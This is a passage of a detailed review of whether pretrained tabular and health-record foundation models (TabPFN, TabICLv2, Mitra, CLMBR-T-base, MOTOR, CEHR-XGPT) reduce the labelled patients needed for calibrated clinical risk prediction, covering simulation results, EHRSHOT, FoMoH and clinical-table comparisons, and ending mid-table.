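Ebrahim drew 150 to 200 development samples per scenario for the pretrained models and 500 for the established methods. He registered the protocol, including the margins for judging differences, on 8 October 2026, before the main run. A pretrained model is "better" than FLIC if the whole 95% interval of the difference lies beyond the margin in its favour, "equivalent" if the interval lies inside the margin on both sides, and "inconclusive" if it crosses the margin. The margin for the true ICI is 0.01, or 0.003 at a 3% event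 rate. For the slope, the distance from 1 may differ by a factor of up to 1.1.

These margins are wide enough that a model with a slope of 0.82 could count as equivalent to one with a slope of 0.90. Even the perfect model was labelled merely "equivalent" to FLIC in 12 of the 48 scenarios on the true ICI and in 17 on the slope. In those scenarios, a pretrained model had practically no chance of being labelled better.

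### Slopes in the smallest samples

On the slope, TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to FLIC in 37 of the 48 core scenarios, and TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 were each equivalent in 36. All three were better than FLIC in the four scenarios with 200 patients and a 3% event rate. None was worse in any scenario. The remaining scenarios, seven for TabPFN-3.5 and eight for each of the other two, were inconclusive.

The pretrained models probably have better slopes than FLIC at 200 patients, although the count does not show this. With a 10% event rate, FLIC's median slope was only 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for TabICLv2. TabPFN-3.5's medians were above 1, ranging from 1.02 to 1.19 across samples of 200 and 500, and Mitra-v2's were mostly close to 1. The comparison with FLIC was inconclusive in all four of these 200-patient scenarios for TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, and in three for TabPFN-3.5. Every inconclusive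 estimate favoured the pretrained model, but the slopes varied too much from sample to sample for the interval to fall on one side of the margin, so these results are not evidence of a tie.

FLIC's problem was severe when there were only six events. Its median slope was 0.53 in the simplest shape, where the regression has the correct form. The four six-event scenarios were also the only ones in which any pretrained model had a better true ICI than FLIC. TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 were better in all four, and Mitra-v2 in two. TabPFN-3.5 improved the ICI by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, which is considerable when the average risk is 3%.

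TabICLv2's results at 200 patients should be read with caution because its documented minimum is 300. That minimum is consistent with how Qu and colleagues pretrained it, using simulated tables of at least 400 rows and making part of each table visible, never fewer than about 300 rows. A hospital with 200 labelled patients is therefore outside the range the network learned from.

A network trained on data with six events might also score well by predicting a risk close to the event rate for every patient. Ebrahim's conclusions are only about calibration, so they don't show whether the pretrained models ranked patients better.

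Pretraining seems to protect against the poor calibration that flexibility usually causes in small samples. At 200 patients, the generalized additive model, which has to learn its curves from the sample, had the worst calibration, with a true ICI of 0.043 to 0.053 against 0.018 to 0.040 for FLIC. The pretrained models can also represent curves, but they were better calibrated than the generalized additive model.

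### Why 3,000 patients were often too few

Ebrahim also asked how many patients each method needs before its predicted risks are reliable. He called a fitted model weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was within 1 percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at a 3% event rate), its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of 0, and its calibration slope was within 0.1 of 1. He considered a sample size large enough if at least 80% of samples of that size gave a weakly calibrated model.

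| Event rate, with 3,000 patients | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 35–50% of samples | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

No method reached 80% at event rates of 3% or 10%, even with 3,000 patients. At 30%, TabPFN-3.5 was the only pretrained model to reach it, and only for the shape with smooth curves. FLIC just reached it for the simplest shape. Each pretrained model therefore counted as needing the same number of patients as FLIC in 9 or 10 of the 12 combinations of shape and event rate, but only because neither reached 80%. When Ebrahim doubled all the tolerances, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 needed more patients than FLIC in 2 of the 12 combinations and fewer in none. This is the study's most direct evidence against the claim that pretraining reduces the number of labelled patients needed.

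The standard is so strict, though, that hardly any method could meet it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer knew every coefficient except the intercept. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, the sample has about 90 events and the standard error of the intercept is about 0.11, already more than the allowed 0.1. Only about two thirds of samples would pass. At a 30% event rate, the intercept is easy to estimate closely enough, but the average risk has to be right to within 1 percentage point and its standard error is about 0.8 points. A pretrained network could do better only if it had outside information about the event rate, and a simulator that produces tables of every kind provides very little.

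Riley's target slope of 0.9 is also at the lower limit of what Ebrahim accepts, so samples of the recommended size will often give a slope below that limit.

### TabICLv2 and its temperature setting

TabICLv2 did much worse than FLIC and TabPFN-3.5 in large samples. At a 10% event rate, its true ICI stopped improving at about 0.013, while theirs fell to between 0.006 and 0.009. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, its average predicted risk was 0.62 to 0.67 percentage points too low, so it underestimated the expected number of events by about a fifth.

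Most of this seems to come from one number. Like other classifiers of this type, TabICLv2 produces a raw score for each outcome, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before that step, the software divides the scores by a temperature T. For a yes-or-no outcome,

predicted log-odds = (score for event − score for no event) / T.

TabICL's API page gives a default temperature of 0.9, which multiplies every log-odds by 1.11. If the risks were correct beforehand, the calibration slope becomes 0.9. The relative error is largest when events are rare. A correct risk of 30% becomes 28.1%, while 10% becomes 8.0% and 3% becomes 2.1%.

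At event rates of 3% and 10%, the share of TabICLv2 models that met the criteria for weak calibration fell as samples grew beyond 1,000 patients. In small samples, the calibration slope varies so much that some models meet them by chance. As samples grow, the slope settles near 0.9, the edge of the accepted range, and the intercept settles too far from 0.

Ebrahim tested the explanation by running TabICLv2 at a temperature of 1.0 on the same simulated patients. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, its slope moved close to 1 and its true ICI fell by about half. The share of samples that gave a weakly calibrated model rose from 8–13% to 62–71%, compared with 74–76% for FLIC. Lowering TabPFN-3.5's temperature from its usual 1.0 to 0.9 worsened its intercept in five of eight scenarios, and the results were inconclusive in the other three. Since only the temperature changed, this is strong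 evidence for the explanation. The test covered only the 10% event rate, but the arithmetic suggests that the temperature also accounts for much of the failure at 3%.

The finding also matters for older studies. According to Prior Labs, the default temperature is 1.0 for TabPFN-3.5 but 0.9 for TabPFN-3 and earlier versions, and the company chose the new value with skewed regression targets in mind. Part of TabPFN-3.5's good result here may therefore come from a choice made for another purpose. Whether 0.9 harms an older version depends on its unadjusted predictions. If they are not extreme enough in small samples, as TabPFN-3.5's tended to be, a lower temperature could improve the calibration slope. Anyone who compares pretrained models on calibration should at least report the temperature, which users can change without retraining the model.

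### One thousand random designs

A fixed grid can favour one method by accident, so Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random. The event rate ranged from 2% to 40%, the sample from 150 to 4,000 patients, the number of predictors from 4 to 30, and the best possible AUROC from 0.65 to 0.90. The strength of curves and interactions also varied. Ebrahim ran each design once, then used a statistical model to relate the difference between each pretrained model and FLIC to the design's settings.

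The pretrained models did better in this simulation than in the grid. Their predicted true ICI was better than FLIC's by more than 0.01 in 25% of designs for TabICLv2 and 38% for Mitra-v2, with TabPFN-3.5 in between. None of the three was worse than FLIC by that much in any design. Their slope was better than FLIC's by more than the margin in 55% to 63% of designs, and worse by more than the margin in 4% to 5%. The gains came mostly in small samples with many predictors.

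That fits the theory. The rough formula for overfitting predicts that the expected slope of a regression fitted to 200 patients at a 10% event rate drops to about 0.37 with 30 coefficients. The core grid always uses eight predictors, so it leaves out settings with many predictors, where regression overfits most.

Ebrahim had registered a check of whether the grid's results carried over to the random designs. The statistical model predicted the result at the settings of each core scenario, and at least 40 of the 48 predictions had to agree with the actual results. Only 12 agreed for TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, and 15 for Mitra-v2. With 200 patients, predictions from the random designs gave the pretrained models a larger advantage than the grid had found. With 3,000, they showed small losses, of 0.006 to 0.012 on average, where the grid mostly had none. After seeing these results, Ebrahim let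 the effect of sample size depend on the number of predictors. This raised the number of agreements to between 26 and 29, still short of the 30 needed for even partial transfer.

Under the protocol, the general result comes from the random designs. The paper's headline conclusion, that these models are "not a shortcut" to calibration, is based more on the grid results and does not describe small samples with many predictors well.

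The results from the random designs also have limitations. The finding "worse in none" depends on a margin of 0.01 at every event rate. In the grid, TabICLv2's clear losses at a 3% event rate were only about 0.004, so that margin would have hidden them. Mitra-v2 ran on 828 designs because the larger ones did not fit in the graphics card's memory, and its advantage should be smallest in large samples. Counted against all 1,000 designs, its 38% becomes 31.5%. The biggest reservation is that the comparison was with Firth's method, which applies a light penalty and which few statisticians would choose for 30 predictors and 20 events. A ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty would shrink the coefficients much more and might close part of the gap, though choosing that penalty from so few events is also unreliable.

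### Real predictors, and what a record model would add

Ebrahim also ran an exploratory version using the characteristics of real patients from a stroke trial, a trauma trial and an intensive-care database. He fitted a logistic regression to the real outcomes, added a U-shaped effect and an interaction, and treated the result as the true risk. He then drew new outcomes from it, with event rates of 10% or 30%. The three pretrained models performed much as they had in the main simulation, with median slopes of 0.97 to 1.08 for TabPFN-3.5, 0.92 to 1.03 for Mitra-v2 and 0.77 to 0.93 for TabICLv2. FLIC did worse. Its median slope was below 1 at every sample size in all three datasets, and with 3,000 patients in the trauma data it was 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the main simulation. The main simulation, with its eight simple predictors, may therefore have overstated how well FLIC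 performs.

In the core scenarios and the random designs, the test patients also come from the same population as the development sample. This is the easiest case for every method. A hospital that applies a model to patients from elsewhere should expect larger errors.

The study provides very little evidence about models pretrained on medical records, because all of its methods receive the same few columns, and in the simulated scenarios those columns have no medical meaning. A record model such as CLMBR-T-base would have no usable input there, since its supposed advantage is summarising long histories of medical codes. Testing that advantage requires real patient histories, with the number of labels reduced in steps.

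## Experiments that cut the number of labelled health records

To test whether pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, researchers usually pretrain a model on health records once, then limit the number of labelled patients. They draw a small sample of labelled patients, fit a simple predictor to the pretrained model's outputs for those patients, and fit a baseline to the same patients' raw histories. They score both on a much larger test set, then repeat the comparison with more labels. Because results from a sample of ten patients can vary by chance, they also draw several samples of each size and average the scores. Plotting the averages against sample size gives the two learning curves and shows where, if anywhere, they cross.

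### EHRSHOT's learning curves

Wornow and colleagues built EHRSHOT in 2023 for experiments with few labelled health records. It contains the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 prediction tasks in four groups. Three tasks concern hospital operations: a stay of at least a week, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care. In five others, the model predicts whether the next result of a lab test will be abnormal, and in six, whether a patient leaving hospital will receive a first diagnosis of a particular disease within a year. In the last, it predicts the findings of a chest X-ray report 24 hours before the report enters the record.

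The researchers compared a linear probe on the record model CLMBR-T-base with boosted trees given counts of every code in the patient's history. Each code also counted towards the broader categories above it, so a code for type 1 diabetes added to the count for diabetes in general. For each k from 1 to 128, the researchers drew k cases and k non-cases for training, and another k of each for choosing the models' settings.

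With up to 64 cases (k = 64), CLMBR-T-base ranked patients better than the boosted trees in all four groups, though neither method learned much from a single case. Its lead was mostly widest between 8 and 128 cases and tended to shrink as labels were added. For new diagnoses, the boosted trees outperformed the pretrained model above 64 cases, including with the full training set.

Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons for this reversal. The first is that CLMBR-T-base learned to predict the next code, which is poor preparation for predicting events over the whole next year. The second is that when a few codes are closely linked to a disease, boosted trees can find them given enough cases, while a summary learned from millions of patients may not keep those codes distinct. Both explanations fit the theory that pretraining lowers variance but adds an error that more labels cannot remove.

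### Celiac disease and the full training set

The reversal is less certain than it looks, at least with the full training set, because the order of the methods changes when the average covers only the five diagnoses other than celiac disease. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists the EHRSHOT leaderboard scores for individual tasks. For celiac disease, CLMBR-T-base had an AUROC of 0.557, barely better than guessing, while logistic regression on code counts reached 0.758.

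| AUROC with all training labels | CLMBR-T-base | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital operations (3 tasks) | 0.824 | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| New diagnoses (6 tasks) | 0.707 | 0.749 | 0.719 |
| Celiac disease only | 0.557 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| New diagnoses without celiac disease | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.718 |

The boosted trees' lead on new diagnoses comes entirely from celiac disease, which has only 13 positive patients in the test set. By the standard formula, an AUROC of about 0.7 measured on 13 positive cases has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so two equally good models could easily differ by 0.1. A gap of 0.2 is less likely to be due to chance, but it is still weak evidence about new-diagnosis tasks in general.

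Logistic regression still has a small lead when celiac disease is excluded. It did better than CLMBR-T-base on pancreatic cancer (0.856 against 0.813), high cholesterol or other blood fats, and lupus, although lupus has only 19 positive test patients. It did worse on heart attack and high blood pressure. On the hospital operations tasks, which have between 75 and 412 positive test patients, CLMBR-T-base beat logistic regression by a much larger margin of 0.105. The firmest conclusion from EHRSHOT is therefore that pretraining helps predict what happens during and soon after a hospital stay. For diagnoses a year ahead, the two models are nearly tied when trained on the full data.

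### How many patients stand behind 64 cases

Machine-learning researchers call these tests "few-shot", where a shot is one labelled example. The name can mislead because finding a few cases of a condition may require checking many patients. If 1% of patients have the condition, a hospital must check about 6,400 to find 64 cases. EHRSHOT's method uses another 64 cases to choose the settings, which brings the total to about 12,800 patients.

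How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. Hospital databases already record death and readmission, so finding 64 cases takes little work if enough patients have passed through the hospital. When an expert has to read charts, billing codes can narrow the search, but the cases found that way may differ from those the codes miss. A small hospital may not have 64 cases of a rare outcome. In one study at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, severely low sodium occurred in 92 of 37,960 admissions. At that rate, finding 64 cases would take about 26,400 admissions.

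In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) moved CLMBR-T-base to two other hospitals. They drew equal numbers of cases and non-cases and reduced only the training set. They kept the validation set, which they used to choose the settings, at its full size of about 15% of the patients, because they assumed hospitals would have larger sets for evaluation anyway. In Toronto, that set has up to 5,700 admissions, so the "128 training examples" are a small part of the labels the method used.

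Balanced sampling also discards most of the non-cases a real hospital would have. A hospital that has checked 6,400 patients to find 64 cases also has 6,336 labelled non-cases. Using all of them instead of only 64 would reduce the standard error by 29% in a comparison of the two groups' average blood values. Both methods would gain from the extra patients, but the baseline might gain more because it has to learn everything from the labelled sample. If so, a crossing point at 64 balanced cases could occur at fewer cases in practice.

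### Turning balanced predictions into risks

A model trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases learns that half of all patients have the outcome. Its predicted risks are therefore far too high for a real population, although the ranking is unaffected. Suppose the true event rate is 2%. A balanced sample that includes every case includes only one in 49 of the non-cases, so among patients with any given history, the odds of the outcome are 49 times too high. The correction divides the predicted odds by 49. For an event rate b and a predicted risk p, Guo and colleagues write it as

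p' = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b)/b).

With b = 0.02, the term (1 − b)/b is 49. A prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 49) = 0.02, the event rate, as it should for a patient with average predicted risk. A prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 49), or about 0.075.

| Prediction after balanced training | Corrected risk at a 2% event rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 |
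| 0.95 | 0.279 |

The correction subtracts the same amount from every patient's log-odds, here ln 49 (about 3.9). It changes the calibration intercept but not the slope, so it does not fix predictions that overfitting has made too extreme.

It also requires the event rate, which a hospital cannot estimate from a balanced sample. If the true rate is 2%, a random sample of 200 patients contains four events on average but could easily contain from one to eight. The estimated rate could therefore range from 0.5% to 4%, which would turn the prediction of 0.8 into a risk of 2% to 14%. A hospital that can count the outcome in its database avoids this problem, but one that relies on chart review has to label a random sample as well as the balanced one.

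EHRSHOT's creators removed many patients without the rarer outcomes when they assembled its 6,739 patients, so those outcomes are more common in the benchmark than at Stanford. Predictions corrected to EHRSHOT's event rates would therefore still overestimate the risk for an ordinary Stanford patient. The higher rates also raise the AUPRC. Wornow and colleagues did not report calibration.

### The Columbia benchmark: 100 to 100,000 labels

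Jeanselme and colleagues kept the natural event rates in their benchmark, FoMoH, which they revised in 2026. They pretrained six health-record models from scratch on 4.0 million patients from Columbia, and again on 292,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive-care patients in Boston. All six models had about 120 million parameters, so size cannot explain the differences in their performance. They then fitted linear probes on 100 to 100,000 labelled records for 14 tasks at Columbia and six in MIMIC-IV.

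The task for each disease includes only patients for whom the prediction is relevant. The stroke task, for example, covers people with high blood pressure, diabetes or another risk factor. This makes ranking patients harder, because a model can no longer score well just by separating sick people from healthy ones.

The baselines were logistic regression and boosted trees, each trained on two versions of the event counts. With few labels, the best pretrained model ranked patients better than the best baseline, except for some rare conditions. The gap often shrank as the number of labels grew. This comparison slightly favours pretraining, because the best of six pretrained models and the best of only four baselines were chosen after testing. It also hides how much the pretrained models differed, so their averages in small samples are more informative.

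| Averages in small samples | Columbia, AUROC | Columbia, calibration error | MIMIC-IV, AUROC | MIMIC-IV, calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOTOR | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Other four pretrained models | 0.59–0.63 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Best baseline | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Only MOTOR was clearly better than the baseline at ranking. CEHR-GPT was about level with the baseline, and the other four models were level or worse. MOTOR was pretrained to estimate the time until each of thousands of codes appears. That task resembles the clinical questions more closely than predicting the next code or filling in a hidden one, which may explain MOTOR's lead, although the models also differ in how they represent time and which parts of the record they use. A hospital that picked one of the six without knowing how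 they compare would have had little reason to expect better ranking than from boosted trees.

Pretraining did not replace a large labelled sample either. The best baseline averaged 0.76 in both databases when it had many labels, while MOTOR averaged 0.69 and 0.70 with few. MOTOR rose to 0.79 with many labels, so its lead over the baseline shrank from 0.05 or 0.06 to 0.03.

### Better ranking, worse risks

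MOTOR had the best ranking in small samples but about twice the baseline's calibration error. At Columbia, all six pretrained models had larger calibration errors than the baseline. In MIMIC-IV, LLAMA (a version of the general language-model design trained on medical codes) matched the baseline's calibration error of 0.06 but had a lower AUROC. The paper does not specify how many labels count as a small sample. The calibration measure appears to be the ECE, because the large-sample averages match the paper's ECE scores and not the scores for its other calibration measure.

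An average error of 7 or 8 percentage points is very large for these tasks. Judging by the models' squared errors, ten of the 14 outcomes at Columbia probably affect fewer than 5% of patients, so an error of that size could exceed the risk itself. A few common outcomes may account for much of the average, but the pretrained models and the baseline all did worse on this measure than giving every patient the correct event rate would have.

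Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that pretraining fails to capture how common the conditions are. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a linear probe has its own intercept and learns the event rate from the labelled patients. Overfitting is at least as plausible, since the penalty on the probe's 768 coefficients was chosen using the same small sample. If overfitting is the cause, recalibration with additional patients should remove much of the error. With large samples, the baseline and almost all the models had average errors of 0.01 or less.

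### Rare diseases and schizophrenia

The pretrained models gained little for ischemic stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which each affect fewer than 1% of the patients in their cohorts. The suggested reason is that pretraining discards information about rare events. Samples that keep the natural event rate also contain few cases. With a 1% event rate, 100 patients include one case on average, so neither method has much to learn from.

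Rarity does not explain the whole pattern. With the full training sets, the best baseline for the leukaemia had an AUROC of 0.720 and the best pretrained model 0.650. But for celiac disease, which is about as rare, MOTOR reached 0.789 and the best baseline 0.581, the opposite of the result on EHRSHOT. The best pretrained models were also ahead for pancreatic cancer (0.782 against 0.729) and lupus (0.750 against 0.716). These scores have standard errors of up to 0.04, so the order of the models could change for several diseases.

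The benchmark is not a good test of logistic regression. For pancreatic cancer and lupus, both versions of the regression had AUROCs between 0.395 and 0.470, worse than guessing, even with the full training sets. On EHRSHOT, logistic regression on code counts reached 0.856 for pancreatic cancer. A problem with how the software fitted the Columbia regressions is a likelier explanation than a limit of the method. The "best baseline" was therefore nearly always boosted trees. The benchmark also does not include a regression on a few predictors chosen by clinicians.

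The clearest success for a simple baseline at Columbia was in predicting which patients with another psychotic disorder would later be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Of the 3,270 patients, 636 (19%) later received the diagnosis. The training set was 60% of the patients, or about 2,000, and many hospitals have about as many labelled patients as this task. Boosted trees on age and event counts had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.759 for MOTOR, the best pretrained model. The trees were also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.041 against 0.074 or more. The difference in AUROC is less certain than the published standard errors of about 0.005 suggest, because the researchers resampled records rather than patients.

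### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which changes the pretrained model's weights, might help when a linear probe fails because the model's outputs lack the right information. Jeanselme and colleagues fine-tuned MOTOR, CEHR-GPT and LLAMA on three tasks where at least one pretrained model had done worse than the baseline. With 100,000 training records, fine-tuning did not consistently close the gap. It failed to improve MOTOR or LLAMA for stroke at Columbia, and it made performance worse for stroke and fatty liver disease in MIMIC-IV. They tried 15 combinations of learning rates for each model, so careless tuning is probably not the reason. A hospital with a few hundred patients would face a greater risk of overfitting.

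Pang and colleagues had more success at the same medical centre with CEHR-XGPT, a later version of CEHR-GPT. Fine-tuning improved its AUROC on all six of their tasks. The largest gain, from 0.741 to 0.783, was in predicting stroke within a year of a first diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. That cohort had 48,314 patients, of whom about 1,700 (3.5%) had a stroke.

On EHRSHOT, where the training sets are much smaller, fine-tuning raised CEHR-XGPT's average AUROC for new diagnoses from 0.740 to 0.759. But it lowered the average of a nearly identical model, trained without two extra objectives about time, from 0.728 to 0.720. That model's AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.539 for celiac disease and from 0.816 to 0.777 for pancreatic cancer. Pang and colleagues conclude that a linear probe may be the safer choice when cases are very rare, but the test sets are too small to confirm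 this. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models received over 5,000 Stanford codes that the linear probes could not use.

Med-BERT, an older model, has to be fine-tuned for each task, like several other early record models. According to Guo and colleagues, it needed an average of 200 to 1,000 training examples per task to outperform the logistic regression that its developers used as a baseline. This reverses the usual pattern, seen in EHRSHOT, where the pretrained model was ahead with few labels and lost its lead as labels were added. The reversal is probably because fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters than a linear probe does, so the predictions depend more on which patients happen to be in the sample. Guo and colleagues instead attribute it to Med-BERT being an encoder-only model, which learns by filling in hidden codes from the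 codes on both sides. They consider such models poor at learning from few examples.

### Does a larger record model need fewer labels?

Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against that explanation in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*. They also used encoder-only networks and fine-tuned all the weights, but their models generally did well with 100 to 1,000 labelled patients. They mainly wanted to find out how large a record model should be, so they pretrained five sizes, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, on the diagnoses and prescriptions of 1.6 million patients from 32 Japanese hospitals. The tasks were to predict a first diagnosis of high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease within a year, or a first prescription of amlodipine (a blood-pressure drug) or pregabalin (a drug for nerve pain).

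Larger models did steadily better at the pretraining task, with the loss falling from 8.22 for the smallest to 5.74 for the largest, but the clinical tasks did not follow this pattern. The models with 32 million or 101 million parameters did best on the two diagnoses. The 11-million-parameter model did best on the two drugs, and it took 54 hours to pretrain instead of 232. Aratake and colleagues suggest that prescribing follows guidelines and is therefore regular enough for a small model to learn, but this is a guess, since there were only two tasks of each type. All the models had four layers, so the study tested wider networks but not deeper ones.

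In every task, the best of the five sizes had a higher AUPRC than boosted trees trained on code counts. Pretrained networks also generally did better than networks of the same design that started from random weights, though the gain was clearer in AUPRC than in AUROC. Aratake and colleagues did not report calibration.

The comparison with boosted trees favours the pretrained models in two ways. A hospital would have to choose the size before seeing the test results, and choosing it by validation would use up some of the labels. The trees may also have had an unsuitable setting, because LightGBM normally requires at least 20 patients in each final group and the researchers did not include this limit in their search over settings. If they left it at the default, trees trained on 100 patients could not use any code that appears in fewer than 20 of them.

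The samples were again half cases and half non-cases, so the largest, with 1,000 patients, contained 500 cases. In the kidney disease task, 2.63% of patients had the outcome. At that rate, 500 cases would be expected among about 19,000 patients.

### Predictions without any labels

Pang and colleagues also tested zero-shot prediction. They used CEHR-XGPT to generate 50 continuations of each test patient's record and counted how many contained the outcome. For readmission within 30 days among patients with heart failure, this method achieved an AUROC of 0.668. A logistic regression trained on labelled patients from the same cohort of 138,337 achieved 0.641, and a linear probe on CEHR-XGPT achieved 0.680. For bypass surgery within a year of a diagnosis of coronary artery disease, the model without the extra time objectives achieved 0.900 with no labels, compared with 0.848 for logistic regression.

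These are strong results for ranking, but the baseline was a logistic regression with default settings. Boosted trees, which were not tested on these tasks at Columbia, might have done better. The model had also been trained on data from patients at the same medical centre, so its training data reflected local coding habits and how often such patients return.

The predicted risks are crude because 50 continuations can only give risks in steps of 2 percentage points. About 4% of the patients with coronary disease had bypass surgery. For a patient with a true risk of 4%, even a perfect simulator would have a 13% chance of producing no surgery in any of the 50 continuations, which would give a predicted risk of zero. More continuations would make the steps finer but require more computing, and they would not correct a model that generates the outcome too often or too rarely. Pang and colleagues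 did not measure calibration, and a hospital could check it only with its own labelled patients.

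## Comparisons on real clinical tables

Record models need long coded histories, but many clinical studies have only a table with one row per patient and perhaps a few dozen columns, such as age, blood results and cancer stage. Tabular foundation models suit such tables, and TabPFN is the best known of them. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that it outperformed all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

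### The original claim

"Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model" tested TabPFN on 29 classification tables, where the task is to predict a category, and 28 regression tables, where it is to predict a number. The tables came from two public benchmark collections that cover many fields. Each table was split ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. TabPFN ran with its default settings and took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification table. The comparison models, which included logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, were tuned for up to four hours.

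On the classification tables, TabPFN had an average normalised AUROC of 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest rival. With tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. Hollmann's team had rescaled the scores on each table so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0, which can make small differences look large. If the AUROCs on a table range from 0.80 to 0.84, a normalised gap of 0.13 is only about 0.005 in ordinary AUROC. TabPFN was usually ahead, but its lead may often have been too small to matter to a doctor.

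On these tables, TabPFN trained on half the rows did as well as default CatBoost trained on all of them. That saving in labels makes the result more directly relevant to small hospitals. Ebrahim found no such saving in the number of simulated patients needed for accurate risk estimates.

### Versions since 2025

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the model has grown. The company released the current version, TabPFN-3.5, in September 2026. The limits below are the largest table sizes for which Prior Labs reports good results or recommends the model.

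| Version | Rows | Columns | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | Numbers only, no missing values |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | Accepts categories, missing values and outliers |
| 2.5 and 2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 | Larger tables |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 200 (more with fewer rows) | Condenses each row before comparing rows; up to 20 times faster than 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | Larger network that also receives each value's rank within its column |

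The ranks should help with skewed lab values, because a blood marker and its logarithm put patients in the same order, so the developer has less need to choose between them. Prior Labs also reports that a slower variant of TabPFN-3.5 won 96% of comparisons with the best conventional method on TabArena, a general benchmark of 51 tables. A win rate, like a normalised score, does not show how large the wins were.

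Most published clinical comparisons used version 2.6 or older, so they may understate the current version's performance, especially on wide tables.

### Twelve clinical tasks

TabPFN's lead is much less clear on clinical data. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN version 2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve yes-or-no prediction tasks. The tasks included survival after colorectal cancer in a São Paulo registry, the spread of liver cancer in an American registry, cardiac amyloidosis and inherited hearing loss. The cohorts had between 788 and 139,528 patients and between 15 and 1,877 columns, and the event rates ranged from 2.5% to 72%. For each task, Shaktah's team retrained every model on 100 random resamples of the training patients and averaged the AUROCs on a fixed test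 set.

TabPFN beat the best competing model in two tasks and lost to it in ten. Most of the differences were smaller than 0.02. The best competing model was LightGBM in six tasks, another boosted-tree program in four, CatBoost in one, and a random forest in one. It was never logistic regression.

Shaktah and colleagues compared TabPFN in each task with whichever of twelve other methods had the highest AUROC on the test set, and TabPFN won two of the twelve tasks. This is a harder test than a comparison with one method chosen in advance. If TabPFN were exactly as good as the five strongest rivals, which are probably the three boosted-tree programs, random forests and a close relative called extra trees, chance would put it first in two tasks out of twelve, which matches the result. However, LightGBM was the best rival in half the tasks, so a developer who chose it in advance would have had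 the best rival that often. The fairest reading is that TabPFN and well-tuned boosted trees ranked these patients about equally well.

The published 95% intervals did not overlap in any task, but they make the ranking look more certain than it is because they reflect only the resampling of training patients, not the random selection of test patients. A 30% test set from the smallest cohort has only about 236 patients, and a different 236 might well have reversed a difference of 0.01.

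The larger problem for a hospital with few labels is that many of the cohorts were far bigger than any it could collect. The researchers cut cohorts above 100,000 patients to that size so that TabPFN could process them, but they did not repeat the comparison on progressively smaller training sets. If TabPFN's advantage lies in small samples, most of these tasks could not have shown it. The main measures were AUROC and running time, so the comparison also doesn't establish how well calibrated the predictions were.

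### Seven, seven and seven

Shaktah and colleagues also list 21 earlier clinical studies that compared TabPFN with other methods. Seven favour TabPFN, seven favour another method and seven have mixed results that depend on the task. Karabacak and various co-authors wrote twelve of the studies, of which three favour TabPFN, five favour another method and four are mixed. Of the other nine, four favour TabPFN, two favour another method and three are mixed.

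Five of Karabacak's studies predict perioperative outcomes, meaning what happens around or soon after an operation. They cover three kinds of neck surgery, the removal of part of the temporal lobe for epilepsy, and the removal of meningiomas, which are tumours of the brain's lining. Another method did better than TabPFN in three of the five, and the results were mixed in the other two. TabPFN did best in three of Karabacak's other studies, which predicted the course of meningioma, glioblastoma and bleeding under the skull after an injury.

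This tally is weak evidence about the current model. Eighteen of the 21 studies came out in 2023 or 2024, before version 2, when the only published TabPFN was meant for 1,000 rows of purely numerical data. Seven wins is also not a bad result, since TabPFN would have come first in only about four of the 21 studies if each had compared it with four equally good rivals.

### Women referred for colposcopy

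A study from a single clinic in China is a more informative test for small hospitals. In *Information rather than architecture*, Wu and Wang (2026) studied 879 women referred for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument. The outcome was CIN2+, meaning precancerous change of grade 2 or worse, or cancer, and 242 women (27.5%) had it. The 15 predictors included age, human papillomavirus (HPV) test results, cytology grade and the clinician's positive or negative verdict, recorded before the biopsy result.

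Wu and Wang compared ten model families by five-fold cross-validation, with all settings fixed in advance. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 0.761 | 0.158 | 0.015 |
| Logistic regression | 0.757 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
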